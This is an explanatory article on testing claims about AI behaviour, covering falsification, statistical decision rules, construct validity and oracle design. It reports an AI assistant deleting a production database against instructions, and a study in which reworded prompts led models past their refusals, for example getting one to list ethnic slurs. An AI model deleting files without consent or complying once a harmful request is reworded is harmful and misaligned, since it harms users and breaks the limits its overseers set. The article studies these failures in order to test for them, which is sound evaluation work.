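# Testing claims about AI behaviour: executable tests, edge conditions and counterexamples

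## Claims about AI behaviour and what could refute them

Behavioural testing checks a claim about an AI system by running the system and observing what it does. A claim here is a statement about how an AI system behaves, what it can do, or why it did something. For example, a developer reports that its chatbot refuses harmful requests, a customer hears that a coding assistant always asks before it deletes anything, or a researcher concludes that a model misbehaved because it took its situation for a simulation. The evidence that would count against a claim depends on the kind of claim, which everyday wording often leaves unclear.

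### Why a single run settles little

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output. At higher temperatures, the choice is partly random. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference can change the rest of the answer.

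In practice, a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports a test in which researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Somebody who asked even ten times would probably not have seen the rarer version. The answers varied because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. They say nearly all model services vary with load in this way.

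Chance has more opportunities to affect an agent, which is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or open web pages, and reads the results, over many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two standard sets. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and some were sensitive to changes in the wording of the instructions.

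*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) contrasts Pass@k, which measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, with Pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. Both figures are accurate, so the same agent can be made to look reliable or unreliable depending on which one is quoted.

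### Five readings of one sentence

The claim "this coding agent never deletes a user's file without consent" could mean any of five things. The agent and every number attached to it are invented, but Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker may mean | What would refute it |
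|---|---|---|
| Universal | In no run does the agent delete a user's file without consent. | One valid run in which it does. |
| Rate | In ordinary work it does so in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. | More deletions, over many runs of ordinary work, than so low a rate would plausibly produce. |
| Capability | It cannot do so, even if someone sets out to make it happen. | One run in which it does, by any route. |
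| Comparative | It does so less often than the previous version. | The new version doing so at least as often on the same tasks, over enough runs to rule out luck. |
| Causal | It spares files because its instructions tell it to ask first. | Files staying just as safe once someone removes that instruction. |

The universal reading is the easiest to refute and the hardest to support. The twentieth-century philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can conclusively verify but one black swan shows to be false. Similarly, a thousand clean runs of the coding agent don't prove that the next will be clean, but one counterexample refutes the claim. A counterexample is a valid test case, meaning one input or scenario with its conditions, on which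 the agent does what the claim rules out.

*On the reliability of programs*, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, illustrates the same difficulty with a machine at Dijkstra's university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at 2^14 a second, trying each of them once would take about 30,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra therefore remarked that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this is too strong when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. That is rarely the case for language models, whose possible inputs include every text a user might type and every file an agent might open. Their output is also sampled, so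 an input that passed today may fail the next time it is tried.

One deletion does not refute the claim if it is read as a claim about a rate. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2010) notes that a contrary observation does not contradict a hypothesis about the probability of an outcome, and that the tester needs a statistical rule for rejecting it. If the agent's violation rate (the share of runs, under stated conditions, in which it breaks the claim) is exactly 1 in 1,000, about 18% of batches of 200 runs will contain at least one deletion, so seeing one would not be very surprising. Three or more would occur in roughly one batch in 900, and few people who saw that would still believe the rate was so low. Statistical bounds make this reasoning exact. A developer who meets one counterexample may reasonably weaken the claim from "never" to "rarely", but "rarely" is a new claim and needs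 its own evidence. A low rate may also offer little reassurance. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

One success shows that an agent can delete a file without consent, at least under those conditions, but failed attempts do not show that it cannot. If twenty people try to trick the agent into deleting a file and give up, they have shown that those twenty approaches did not work on those occasions. Popper illustrated the difficulty with the claim "unicorns exist", since failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none somewhere else. Better support for "cannot" has to come from something other than more attempts. For programs, Dijkstra advised reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead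 of treating it as a black box. If the operating system gives the agent's account no right to delete anything, that restriction is better evidence than further failed attempts, for as long as it holds.

Claims that a model can do something can also mislead, because the model's success may show a narrower ability than the one claimed. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't name it will be able to pick it from the list. Similarly, a high score on a multiple-choice test is good evidence that a model can pick the right option, but weaker evidence that it knows the subject.

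A claim that one system is "safer" than another can mean that it goes wrong less often or less badly. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, scoring a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. If the old version of the coding agent commits low-severity violations in 10% of tasks and the new version commits high-severity ones in 4%, the new version has the higher risk, 0.04 against 0.025, even though it breaks rules less than half as often. The same study found that actual models were also uneven across qualities. The most capable recent models committed markedly fewer violations, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

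A hypothesis or an agent can also do better than a rival and still be poor. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, discusses an observer who sees one white swan and weighs two hypotheses, that all swans are black and that 90% of swans are white. The sighting refutes the first hypothesis but barely supports the second, since it would fit a figure of 30% as well. Similarly, an agent that deletes fewer files than a reckless predecessor can be called safer, but the comparison doesn't establish that it is safe.

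The usual mistake with causal claims is to measure a behaviour and then assert its cause without testing it. Batalis, a biochemist by training, gives an example from the laboratory. A test finds less of a certain protein in treated cells than in untreated ones, and the researchers conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But the test measured only the amount of protein, and the cells may be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. Similarly, if an agent has never deleted a file without permission, the reason may be the instruction to ask first, the model's training, or the lack of any task that gave it occasion to delete something. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester has to change the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2025) argues for this kind of work on agents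 in general, with systematic observation and perturbation alongside the usual outcome scores.

### When a failed test may be the test's fault

A counterexample to a "never" claim is less decisive than it has looked so far, because a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed", in the words of Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who raised the problem at the start of the twentieth century. W. V. O. Quine later extended it from physics to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out their argument.

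Suppose a test of the coding agent ends with a file missing. To blame the agent, the tester must assume that the file was there at the start, that it belonged to the user, that no other program removed it, and that nothing the user typed amounted to consent. Any of these assumptions could be false. Such errors are also common in published tests. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, 24 contained flawed answer keys, ambiguous specifications or similar errors. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the agents' accuracy rose. The agents' stated confidence also tended to match their results better, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

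The same reasoning can serve as an excuse for keeping a claim after a test contradicts it. Quine held that one can keep any belief "come what may" by adjusting enough of the others, and a developer defending a product has a motive to do so. Popper's remedy was to ask whether the adjustment leads to a new prediction that could itself fail. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where the planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but no such planet was there. Both proposals met Popper's standard because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet.

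The explanation that a backup program removed the missing file can be tested by switching the program off, running the test many more times, and checking whether files still vanish. Calling the run a fluke offers no prediction to test. Nor does it defend a claim of "never", because a rare violation is still a violation, even though a second run may well come out clean when outputs are sampled. Other claims can't be contradicted by any result. Popper complained that psychoanalysts could use the same theory to explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one. "The agent treats files responsibly" has a similar problem if its defenders are free to call every deletion tidiness and every refusal to delete caution.

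### When a passed test counts in favour

Popper thought that passing tests never gives grounds for believing that a theory is true, or even likely. Most people who commission tests of AI systems want such grounds. Mayo argues that data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a severe test, meaning that the data agree with the hypothesis and, with high probability, would have agreed less well if it were false.

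Twenty requests to add comments to a program would be a worthless test of the file-deletion claim, because an agent that wiped files whenever a disk filled up would also pass. Even with well-chosen tasks, 20 runs may be too few. If the agent deletes files in 1% of runs, there is still an 82% chance that it will delete none in 20 runs. On Mayo's account, the method must be capable of finding flaws, and a sincere attempt to find them is not enough. Trying several sets of tasks and reporting only the one with the clean result ruins that capability, however good each set was.

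Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, the philosophers and psychologist whom Mayo answers, dispute this. They hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under the competing hypotheses, however severe the procedure was. Yet they grant that severity must enter the account somewhere, and it clearly matters when someone designs the test. If a team cannot name a fault that its test would probably have caught, it has little to report when the test finds none.

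### The four parts of an executable test

An executable test is one that a second person could run and judge by the same rules. It has four parts: a claim, worded so that some result would contradict it; the test cases to run the system on; an oracle, the rule, program or person that decides whether an output violates the claim; and a decision rule, fixed beforehand, that determines the verdict from the number of violations.

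For the coding agent, the claim might be that it deletes no file that existed before the run unless the user agreed to the deletion in that conversation. The oracle could be a script that compares the lists of files before and after, with a person checking the conversation for agreement whenever a file is missing. The choice of test cases and the decision rule depend on whether the claim means "never" or "in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of ordinary work". To test "never", a tester may choose the cases most likely to cause a deletion, such as a full disk and an instruction to "clean up", and one valid counterexample refutes the claim. To test the rate, the tester needs a representative sample of ordinary work, because cases chosen to provoke deletions would not show how often they happen in ordinary use. With 200 such runs, a sensible rule would reject the claim if three or more runs had deletions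 without the user's agreement. Zero would not be enough to confirm the claim, because an agent that made such deletions in 1 run in 200, five times the claimed limit, would still have a 37% chance of making none in 200 runs.

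## Rewriting a claim so that a result could contradict it

Operationalising a claim means restating it as a test that someone can run, with specified inputs, conditions and observations. The tester splits the claim into single assertions, fixes the version and settings of the system, fixes the range of inputs that the claim covers, and then defines each vague word by something observable. The definitions come after the range of inputs because they depend on it. For example, "a user's file" needs a more careful definition if the agent can reach the whole computer than if it can reach only one folder. Before the first run, the tester writes down which results would count against the claim.

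### One sentence, several assertions

The claim that a coding agent never deletes a user's file without consent rules out three different failures. The agent might delete a file without asking, delete it after asking and being refused, or get permission to delete one folder and delete another along with it. Each failure needs its own test cases, because a test in which no simulated user ever mentions deletion could catch only the first. Splitting the claim also shows a developer what to repair, because the result can be "the agent exceeded its permission in 3 of 600 runs" (an invented figure) instead of "the claim failed".

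Some sentences join a behaviour to an explanation. If a product page says that the agent avoids deleting files because it understands how much they matter to people, the part about understanding is a separate claim that is much harder to test.

### Which system and which inputs

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, including the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the tools it can call, the permissions of its account and settings such as temperature. Changing any of these may affect what happens to files. How people reach the model can matter too. Programs send requests to a model through an interface called an API. As the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states, API scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, are an unreliable guide to how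 the chatbot will do. A tester who uses the API should therefore word the claim as one about the API.

For the file-deletion claim, the record might specify version 3.2 of the agent, running on Linux with its standard system prompt, default temperature, and permission to read, write and delete files inside the user's project folder. This agent is invented, but a second person could set up the same system from a record this specific.

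The claim should also state which inputs it covers, including whether it covers people who try to trick the agent, files with hidden instructions, or requests in Hindi. The journalist 林 (2026), in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, describes a study by Oluwasanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues at Stanford, who point out that the main safety benchmarks are almost all in English. A model's safeguards may stop working on translated prompts. A tester who has used only English prompts should say so in the claim.

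A claim can have a narrow scope, as long as the scope doesn't shrink after each failure. A developer who learns that the agent wipes files when the disk fills up can keep the word "never" in the claim by adding "while there is free disk space", and can add another exception after the next failure. The best guide to scope is how people will use the claim. Users will ask a coding agent to tidy folders and free up space, so the claim has to cover those requests, but it doesn't have to cover a user who rewrites the agent's own software.

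### Giving vague words an observable meaning

Once a file has gone missing, people could argue about what each word in the file-deletion claim means, even though the words look plain. The definitions below are one possible set.

| Word | Definition | Cases that it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes | After the run, the file's earlier contents are no longer anywhere in the project folder or the system's bin. | Overwriting a file with new text counts. Moving it to the bin does not. |
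| A user's file | Any file that was in the project folder when the run began. | A settings file that the user has forgotten counts. A temporary file that the agent made during the run does not. |
| Without consent | Before the deletion, the user had sent no message agreeing to remove that file or the folder that held it. | "Delete the logs folder" gives consent for the logs. "Clean up this project" gives none. |
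| Never | In no run within the stated scope. | One such deletion refutes the claim. |

Someone may object that "clean up this project" does give consent. An agent could fail under the table's definition of consent and pass under the objector's, so the claim being tested depends on the definition. Neither definition is the correct one, but a reader who relies on the result needs to know which one the tester used.

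Words for mental abilities are much harder to define in this way. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop at the institute where researchers showed how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. They had almost no shared view of what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or of whether AI systems reason at all. A tester can still define reasoning as a score above 80% on some set of puzzles, but other people can accept the score and deny that it shows reasoning.

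### Writing down the refuting result in advance

A tester who decides what counts as a failure after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to discount an unwelcome one. For the file-deletion claim, a plan written in advance might specify 600 runs (an invented number) for each of the three assertions and state that one deletion without consent refutes the assertion being tested. The plan should also cover less clear-cut results. If the logs show that another program removed the file, the tester voids the run and repeats it. If two reviewers disagree about whether a message gave consent, the tester adds the run to a separate count of unclear cases and publishes that count.

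The plan should also specify what a clean result would mean. An agent that breaks the rule in 1 run in 200 has only about a 5% chance of completing 600 runs without a violation, so a clean result would be fair evidence that the violation rate in such runs is lower than 1 in 200.

Builders of AI systems seldom publish such criteria for their own claims, at least in the one area where someone has counted. *The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 popular open-source projects that call themselves cognitive architectures. These projects connect a language model to modules named after concepts from the science of the mind, such as "global workspace" or "theory-of-mind engine". Only one project came with falsification criteria that a person could run. It computes a quantity, φ, that is supposed to measure how integrated a system is, and its criteria require φ to be about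 zero when someone shuffles the system's history.

Many of the other projects were hard to check. The documentation of 13 pointed to no code, and that of 25 pointed to at least one missing file. Of the 186 missing files, 159 had never existed in the project's visible history, so these were mostly modules that developers had announced but never written. The search for falsification criteria was automatic and looked for statements with numerical thresholds, so it may have missed criteria in other forms, but such criteria would still be rare even if it missed several.

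Before downloading any project, Chen and colleagues wrote down which results would refute their predictions. They predicted that at least half of the projects would point to missing code, that projects with more cognitive vocabulary would have a larger share of missing files, and that three classic cognitive architectures would do better than the new ones. All three predictions failed by the standards they had set. The third failed narrowly. After the first analysis, the researchers added two more classic architectures, and none of the five had a missing file, but with so few of them the difference was still not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059, where the plan required less than 0.05).

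Whether the prediction that at least half of projects would point to missing code passed or failed depended on a case that the plan had overlooked. When a project's documentation mentions no code, the share of missing files is zero out of zero. Before scoring anything, the researchers decided to count the 13 such projects as having no missing files. As a result, 42% of projects pointed to missing code, and the prediction failed. Leaving those projects out would have raised the figure to 54%, and the prediction would have passed. The researchers reported both figures. A plan for the file-deletion test could have a similar gap if it had no rule for runs in which the agent crashes before it touches any file. Counting those runs as clean would make the agent look safer than the test had shown.

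### What a score is evidence for

Construct validity is how well a test measures the abstract property that people use it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe intelligence directly and have to infer it from people's answers. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) call such a property a construct and contrast it with a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook. On their account, a test can be valid only for a particular claim, and the same score may support one claim well and another badly.

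Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions that experts wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel points out that Anthropic presented a GPQA score of 87% as its evidence for the "graduate level reasoning" of Claude Opus 4.5. Someone might take the same score to mean that the model can help with school homework, or that it can write a research paper.

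The most modest claim is that a model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. GPQA measures this directly, but testers still need to check whether its 448 questions cover the three sciences properly (content validity) and whether the accuracy holds up on similar tests (external validity). Salaudeen and colleagues rate GPQA's coverage as fairly strong because experts wrote the questions, although some topics may be missing. In the paper that introduced GPQA, they found no comparison with other multiple-choice science tests.

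A claim that the model answers graduate-level science questions in general, whatever their format, also needs evidence of criterion validity, meaning that models with higher GPQA scores also do better on other graduate-level science tests, such as the examinations of real graduate programmes. The GPQA paper has no such evidence either. It does show that human experts score much better than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge.

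Claiming that the model can reason requires evidence that GPQA's questions draw on the various skills that make up reasoning, that scores rise with other measures of reasoning, and that they don't simply follow how much a model knows or has memorised. Psychologists call the last two convergent and discriminant validity. Salaudeen and colleagues found none of this established for GPQA, and concluded that the score still supports narrower claims than that the model can reason. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on their paper, reduces the method to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

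A score can be useful even if nobody knows what construct it measures. If GPQA accuracy reliably predicted how much a model helps chemists, a laboratory could use it to choose models without knowing whether it measures reasoning. Describing what a model is like, rather than predicting how useful it will be, requires a stronger standard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, adopts a causal one from the psychologist Denny Borsboom: a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. One hypothetical example in the chapter is a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial site. Repeating the test gives nearly the same rankings, but the best models are exactly those that trained on the site, so differences in memory cause the differences in scores.

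Correlations alone cannot establish such a cause, because different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the causal account with two others and favours the one based on nomological networks, which map how a construct relates to other constructs and to things that people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues also consider such maps essential and say that the field of AI lacks one. Researchers often skip even the simpler check of comparing a benchmark with others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, records a comparison with results on similar benchmarks in 160 cases and none in 294. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that the comparison can also mislead, because hardly any benchmark has been validated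 and the one used for comparison may itself be invalid.

The benchmark BBQ, which developers use to test for social bias, shows that a benchmark can measure something quite different from what its name suggests. A typical question describes a short scene with two people from different social groups and asks something about them. The possible answers are one person, the other, or "not enough information". In many questions, the scene deliberately omits the information needed to choose between the two people. According to 林, Koyejo, Truong and colleagues found that BBQ comes closer to measuring reading comprehension than bias. A biased model that notices the missing information will answer "not enough information" and look unbiased, while an unbiased model that doesn't notice will pick one of the people and look biased.

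Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) offers separate evidence for this. It analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found two main abilities behind them, general reasoning and safety. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. The safety figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because "safety" in this analysis mostly reflects how models respond to harmful requests, and a model could refuse all of those and still be biased. The analysis is also limited to models from March 2025 or earlier.

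Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, came closer to a causal test because they changed the score on purpose. They used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, that had not been trained to follow instructions. Adding a single worked example to the prompt raised its accuracy on BBQ from 79.9% to 99.0% but made the model no fairer. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model is unbiased, though it still supports the plainer claim that the model answers "cannot tell" when a passage leaves a question open.

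### Testing the claims in two system cards

Developers publish many of their claims about a model in its system card, which reports the model's tests, behaviour, limits and risks. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such claims into tests. Their method, LEST, is to start from the card and work out which prompts would test each claim. They applied it to the cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the topics of mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias.

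Software extracted 178 candidate statements from the cards, and three researchers decided by majority vote that 56 of them were claims. A statement counted as a claim if it asserted a concrete result, property or behaviour of the model, or described its training. Future plans, example prompts, advice to users and descriptions of a benchmark or test method did not count.

The researchers then asked whether an outsider could test each claim by sending the model prompts. They answered no if the claim concerned one component in isolation, such as a filter, or internal behaviour or a testing process that users cannot observe. Any other claim was testable if it contained a measurable rate, or if some prompt could objectively confirm or contradict it. By these rules 29 of the 56 claims were testable, 20 of Claude's 31 and 9 of GPT-5.5's 25. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behaviour or testing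 processes, 6 concerned single components, and 3 could not be settled by any prompt. The developer may well be able to test some of these, because it can see more than an outsider.

The test prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 requests that a model ought to refuse. The researchers chose 97 that fitted the three topics and matched a prompt to a claim only if at least two of them judged that the reply would be evidence about that claim. Twelve of the 29 testable claims had no matching prompt, so even a perfect score on these prompts would not be evidence about those 12.

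The researchers also had to decide for which claims they should look for a refusal. One card states that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". A model that complies with such a request is behaving as the card says, and only a long series of refusals would count against the claim. They judged that a switch from refusing to complying would be evidence against 11 of the 29 claims, and nine of those 11 had a matching prompt.

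Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts. Software then reworded the prompts in seven ways. It replaced words with near-synonyms, inserted an adjective or adverb, removed one, changed the first person to the third, changed the third person to the first, paraphrased the whole request, or named a different social group. It could apply several changes in turn, and it discarded results that were ungrammatical or differed too much from the original. This left 1,836 reworded prompts.

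Three judge models, language models that label other models' replies, flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but complied with a rewording. Human checkers upheld only 19. In most of the rest, either the rewording had lost the harmful intent or the reply did not comply. The 19 failures contradicted 6 of the 9 claims. Moshood and colleagues report observing no counterexample to the other three, but avoid calling them verified.

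The figure of 6 out of 9 depends heavily on one reply. Four of the six contradicted claims concern how Claude handles mental health and self-harm, and the breakdown of results shows only one upheld failure by Claude on that topic, so a single reply must have contradicted all four. One reply can legitimately contradict several claims, but if the checkers misjudged this one, four of the six contradictions disappear.

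The same breakdown implies that 10 of the 19 upheld failures contradict nothing in either card. Six were Claude's replies to prompts on violent content that the researchers had not matched with either of the two testable claims on that topic. The other four were GPT-5.5's replies on bias, a topic on which the researchers found no claims in its card. An ordinary benchmark would still reasonably count all ten as safety failures.

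The study's opening example is harder to accept as a counterexample. In discussing Claude's results on BBQ, the system card says that the model declines to answer some questions despite having enough information, which makes it less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues tested this sentence with requests for ethnic slurs. Claude refused the original request. In five runs out of five, it answered a rewording that named a different group and no longer asked for the worst terms, presenting its list as possibly useful for education or content moderation. The researchers argue that the quoted clause means the model produces no unfair outputs, and that a list of slurs contradicts it.

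In context, however, the clause is about the habit of declining to answer. Listing slurs is not declining to answer, and a request for slurs is nothing like a BBQ question, so the card's sentence could be true whatever the model does with such requests. The reply does refute another claim, that Claude Opus 4.8 refuses to list slurs however someone words the request. Many users would care more about that claim, but it isn't in the card. The card's sentence contains two assertions: the model declines some questions it could answer, and declining them does not lead to unfair outputs. Separating them before testing would have shown that a request for slurs tests neither.

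In the researchers' defence, a hasty reader could take the clause as a general promise, and at least two of the three judged refusal to be the right thing to look for. They agreed only moderately on such judgements, though, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.457, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. For whether a statement was a claim at all, their kappa was 0.912. Apparently people can recognise a claim much more reliably than they can say what would refute it, which is a good reason to have several people decide what would count as a refutation before the test and to publish their disagreements. Without the disputed example, LEST contradicts five of the remaining eight claims, four of them with the same reply.

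### Claims about what happens inside the model

Some claims are hard to test with prompts because they are about how a model arrives at its answers. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that no behavioural test can settle them. A claim that a system reasons or understands is about the process behind its outputs, and different processes can produce the same outputs. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an enormous table listing a sensible reply to every possible input. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would behave just like an intelligent being but would not reason. On this view, harder or cleaner benchmarks would not help, because they would still record only whether the outputs were right.

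The same objection seems to apply to people, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts. The computer scientist Alan Turing made this reply in 1950, when he proposed to judge machines by their conversation. Konigsberg answers that we have other evidence about people, because we know that they have nervous systems like ours, grew up as we did and share our evolutionary history. With a machine, the only evidence is its behaviour.

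The best reply comes from the history of psychology, which Konigsberg himself recounts. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether the two figures were the same object seen from different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of difference between the figures. Comparing lists of features should not take longer for a larger angle, so the natural explanation is that people were turning one figure in their minds until it matched the other. The evidence for this was entirely behavioural, but it included response times, and a record of right and wrong answers would not have been enough to show it.

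Behaviour can therefore be evidence about a process when rival processes would produce different behaviour and the tester records enough to tell them apart. Suppose someone suspects that a model multiplies by recalling stored answers. There are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for any model to store all the answers. If the model correctly multiplies randomly chosen pairs without a calculator, it isn't recalling the answers, though the test doesn't show which method it uses instead. Something like Block's table could explain such results only in principle, because no model could store it.

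This reply has limits. Konigsberg accepts that behavioural evidence is necessary and denies only that it is sufficient. Psychologists combined it with theories of what happens in the mind. One of them, John Anderson, argued in 1978 that some of these theories differ in structure but predict exactly the same behaviour. In such cases, we could decide between them only by looking inside the system.

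To test a claim about an inner process, the tester should name at least one rival process and write down an observation that would differ depending on which process the model uses. "The model reasons its way through these puzzles" might become "its accuracy falls by less than five points when someone changes the names and numbers", since a model that had memorised the published puzzles should do much worse on the altered ones. The product page's claim that the coding agent understands how much files matter could become a prediction that it asks for confirmation more often before deleting the only copy of a file than before deleting one it could easily recreate. An agent with a fixed rule to ask every time would show no such difference, so finding one would rule out that rule but leave open whether the agent understands anything.

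## Deciding what counts as a violation

After defining the words in a claim, a tester needs an oracle, a way to decide whether each output meets those definitions. Testers can often produce new inputs easily but often struggle to tell whether the outputs are right, which software researchers call the oracle problem. A second program can check a calculator by redoing the sum, but a chatbot's advice on a family quarrel has no reference answer to compare it with.

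Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists four properties of language models that make the problem worse: their outputs are open-ended, one input can have many acceptable answers, small changes in context can alter the answer, and the same input can produce different outputs. Even people may disagree about what a correct answer is. Labelled examples for testing are also scarcer than they used to be. Developers who trained a system from scratch had to collect them, but those who build on a ready-made model can do without them, so they usually have none to test with.

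Violations are much harder to identify for some claims than for others. A program can check most of the claim about deleted files, but a person has to judge every reply to test the claim that "the chatbot gives fair advice".

### Checking files against a consent log

An exact checker is a program that applies a fixed rule, such as whether some code compiles or whether a reply has fewer than 100 words. It gives the same result every time it checks the same output, and it takes very little compute to run on a million outputs. However, the rule may be narrower than what people care about, since code can compile, pass its tests and still do the wrong thing.

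For agents, the checker often compares the state of the environment before and after the run, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. A script that compared only lists of file names would miss an agent that empties a file and leaves the name in place. A better check for the invented coding agent looks at the contents:

1. Before the run, the script copies the project folder and computes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes whenever the contents change.
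2. During the run, the operating system records the time of every change to a file, in a log that the agent cannot edit.
3. After the run, the script searches the project folder and the bin for each original fingerprint. If it finds the fingerprint, the file has survived, wherever it is now.
4. If a fingerprint has vanished, the script searches the consent log for an earlier message in which the user agreed to remove that file or the folder that held it. If there is none, it flags the run.

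The consent log records which files the user agreed to lose, and when. If a simulated user follows a script, the tester can prepare the entries in advance. The meaning of a bare "yes" depends on what the agent asked, so the simulated user should name the file in every reply. With a real user, a person has to read the conversation and decide what counts as agreement.

Ordinary editing is a bigger problem. When the agent adds even one comment to a program, the file's fingerprint changes. The earlier definition requires a file's previous contents to survive somewhere, so the script would flag nearly every useful run. The definition should instead count a change to a file as deletion only if fewer than half of its earlier lines survive and the user did not ask for a rewrite. Half is arbitrary, so the tester should set this threshold before the first run and have a person review the cases close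 to it.

| What the agent does | What the check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the user's notes with new text | The name remains, but hardly any of the old lines | Violation, unless the user asked for a rewrite |
| Empties a settings file | The name remains, but the file has no contents | Violation, unless the user agreed |
| Moves a file to another project folder or the bin | The same fingerprint in a new place | No violation |
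| Moves a draft onto an existing file, replacing it | The draft's fingerprint, but not that of the replaced file | Violation, unless the user agreed to lose the replaced file |
| Deletes a temporary file that it made during the run | A file that was not there at the start | No violation |
| Deletes a temporary file left over from an earlier run | A file that was there at the start | Violation by the letter of the definition |
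| Deletes one of two identical copies | The fingerprint of the other copy | No violation, though a user might object |

The tester can avoid the leftover temporary files by starting every run from a fresh folder. For empty files, the script should compare names as well as fingerprints. All empty files have the same fingerprint, so without the names the script would miss the deletion of one if any other remained. The loss can matter because some programs rely on an empty file with a particular name.

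An agent that deletes a file and then restores it would also pass a before-and-after comparison. The definition allows this, but the log from step 2 would show the deletion, and a user whose computer crashed before the agent restored the file would have lost it. No comparison of files would show that the agent had read a private letter, because reading a file doesn't change its contents.

### Comparing an output with a reference answer

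A reference answer is one that someone approved before the test. Comparing an output with it is trivial for a multiple-choice question, but two free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words. Testers therefore often give a judge model both the output and the reference, which is an easier task than judging the output alone.

A model judge can work nearly as well as a human check. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that draw on retrieved documents. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, compared each reply with a summary of the unsafe answer that the question might elicit. On 100 examples, the judge agreed with two human annotators 96% and 95% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time. But the judge returned no label for 5% of the 6,920 replies, and the researchers counted these as not matching the unsafe answer. If all of them matched, the measured rate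 of unsafe answers was five percentage points too low.

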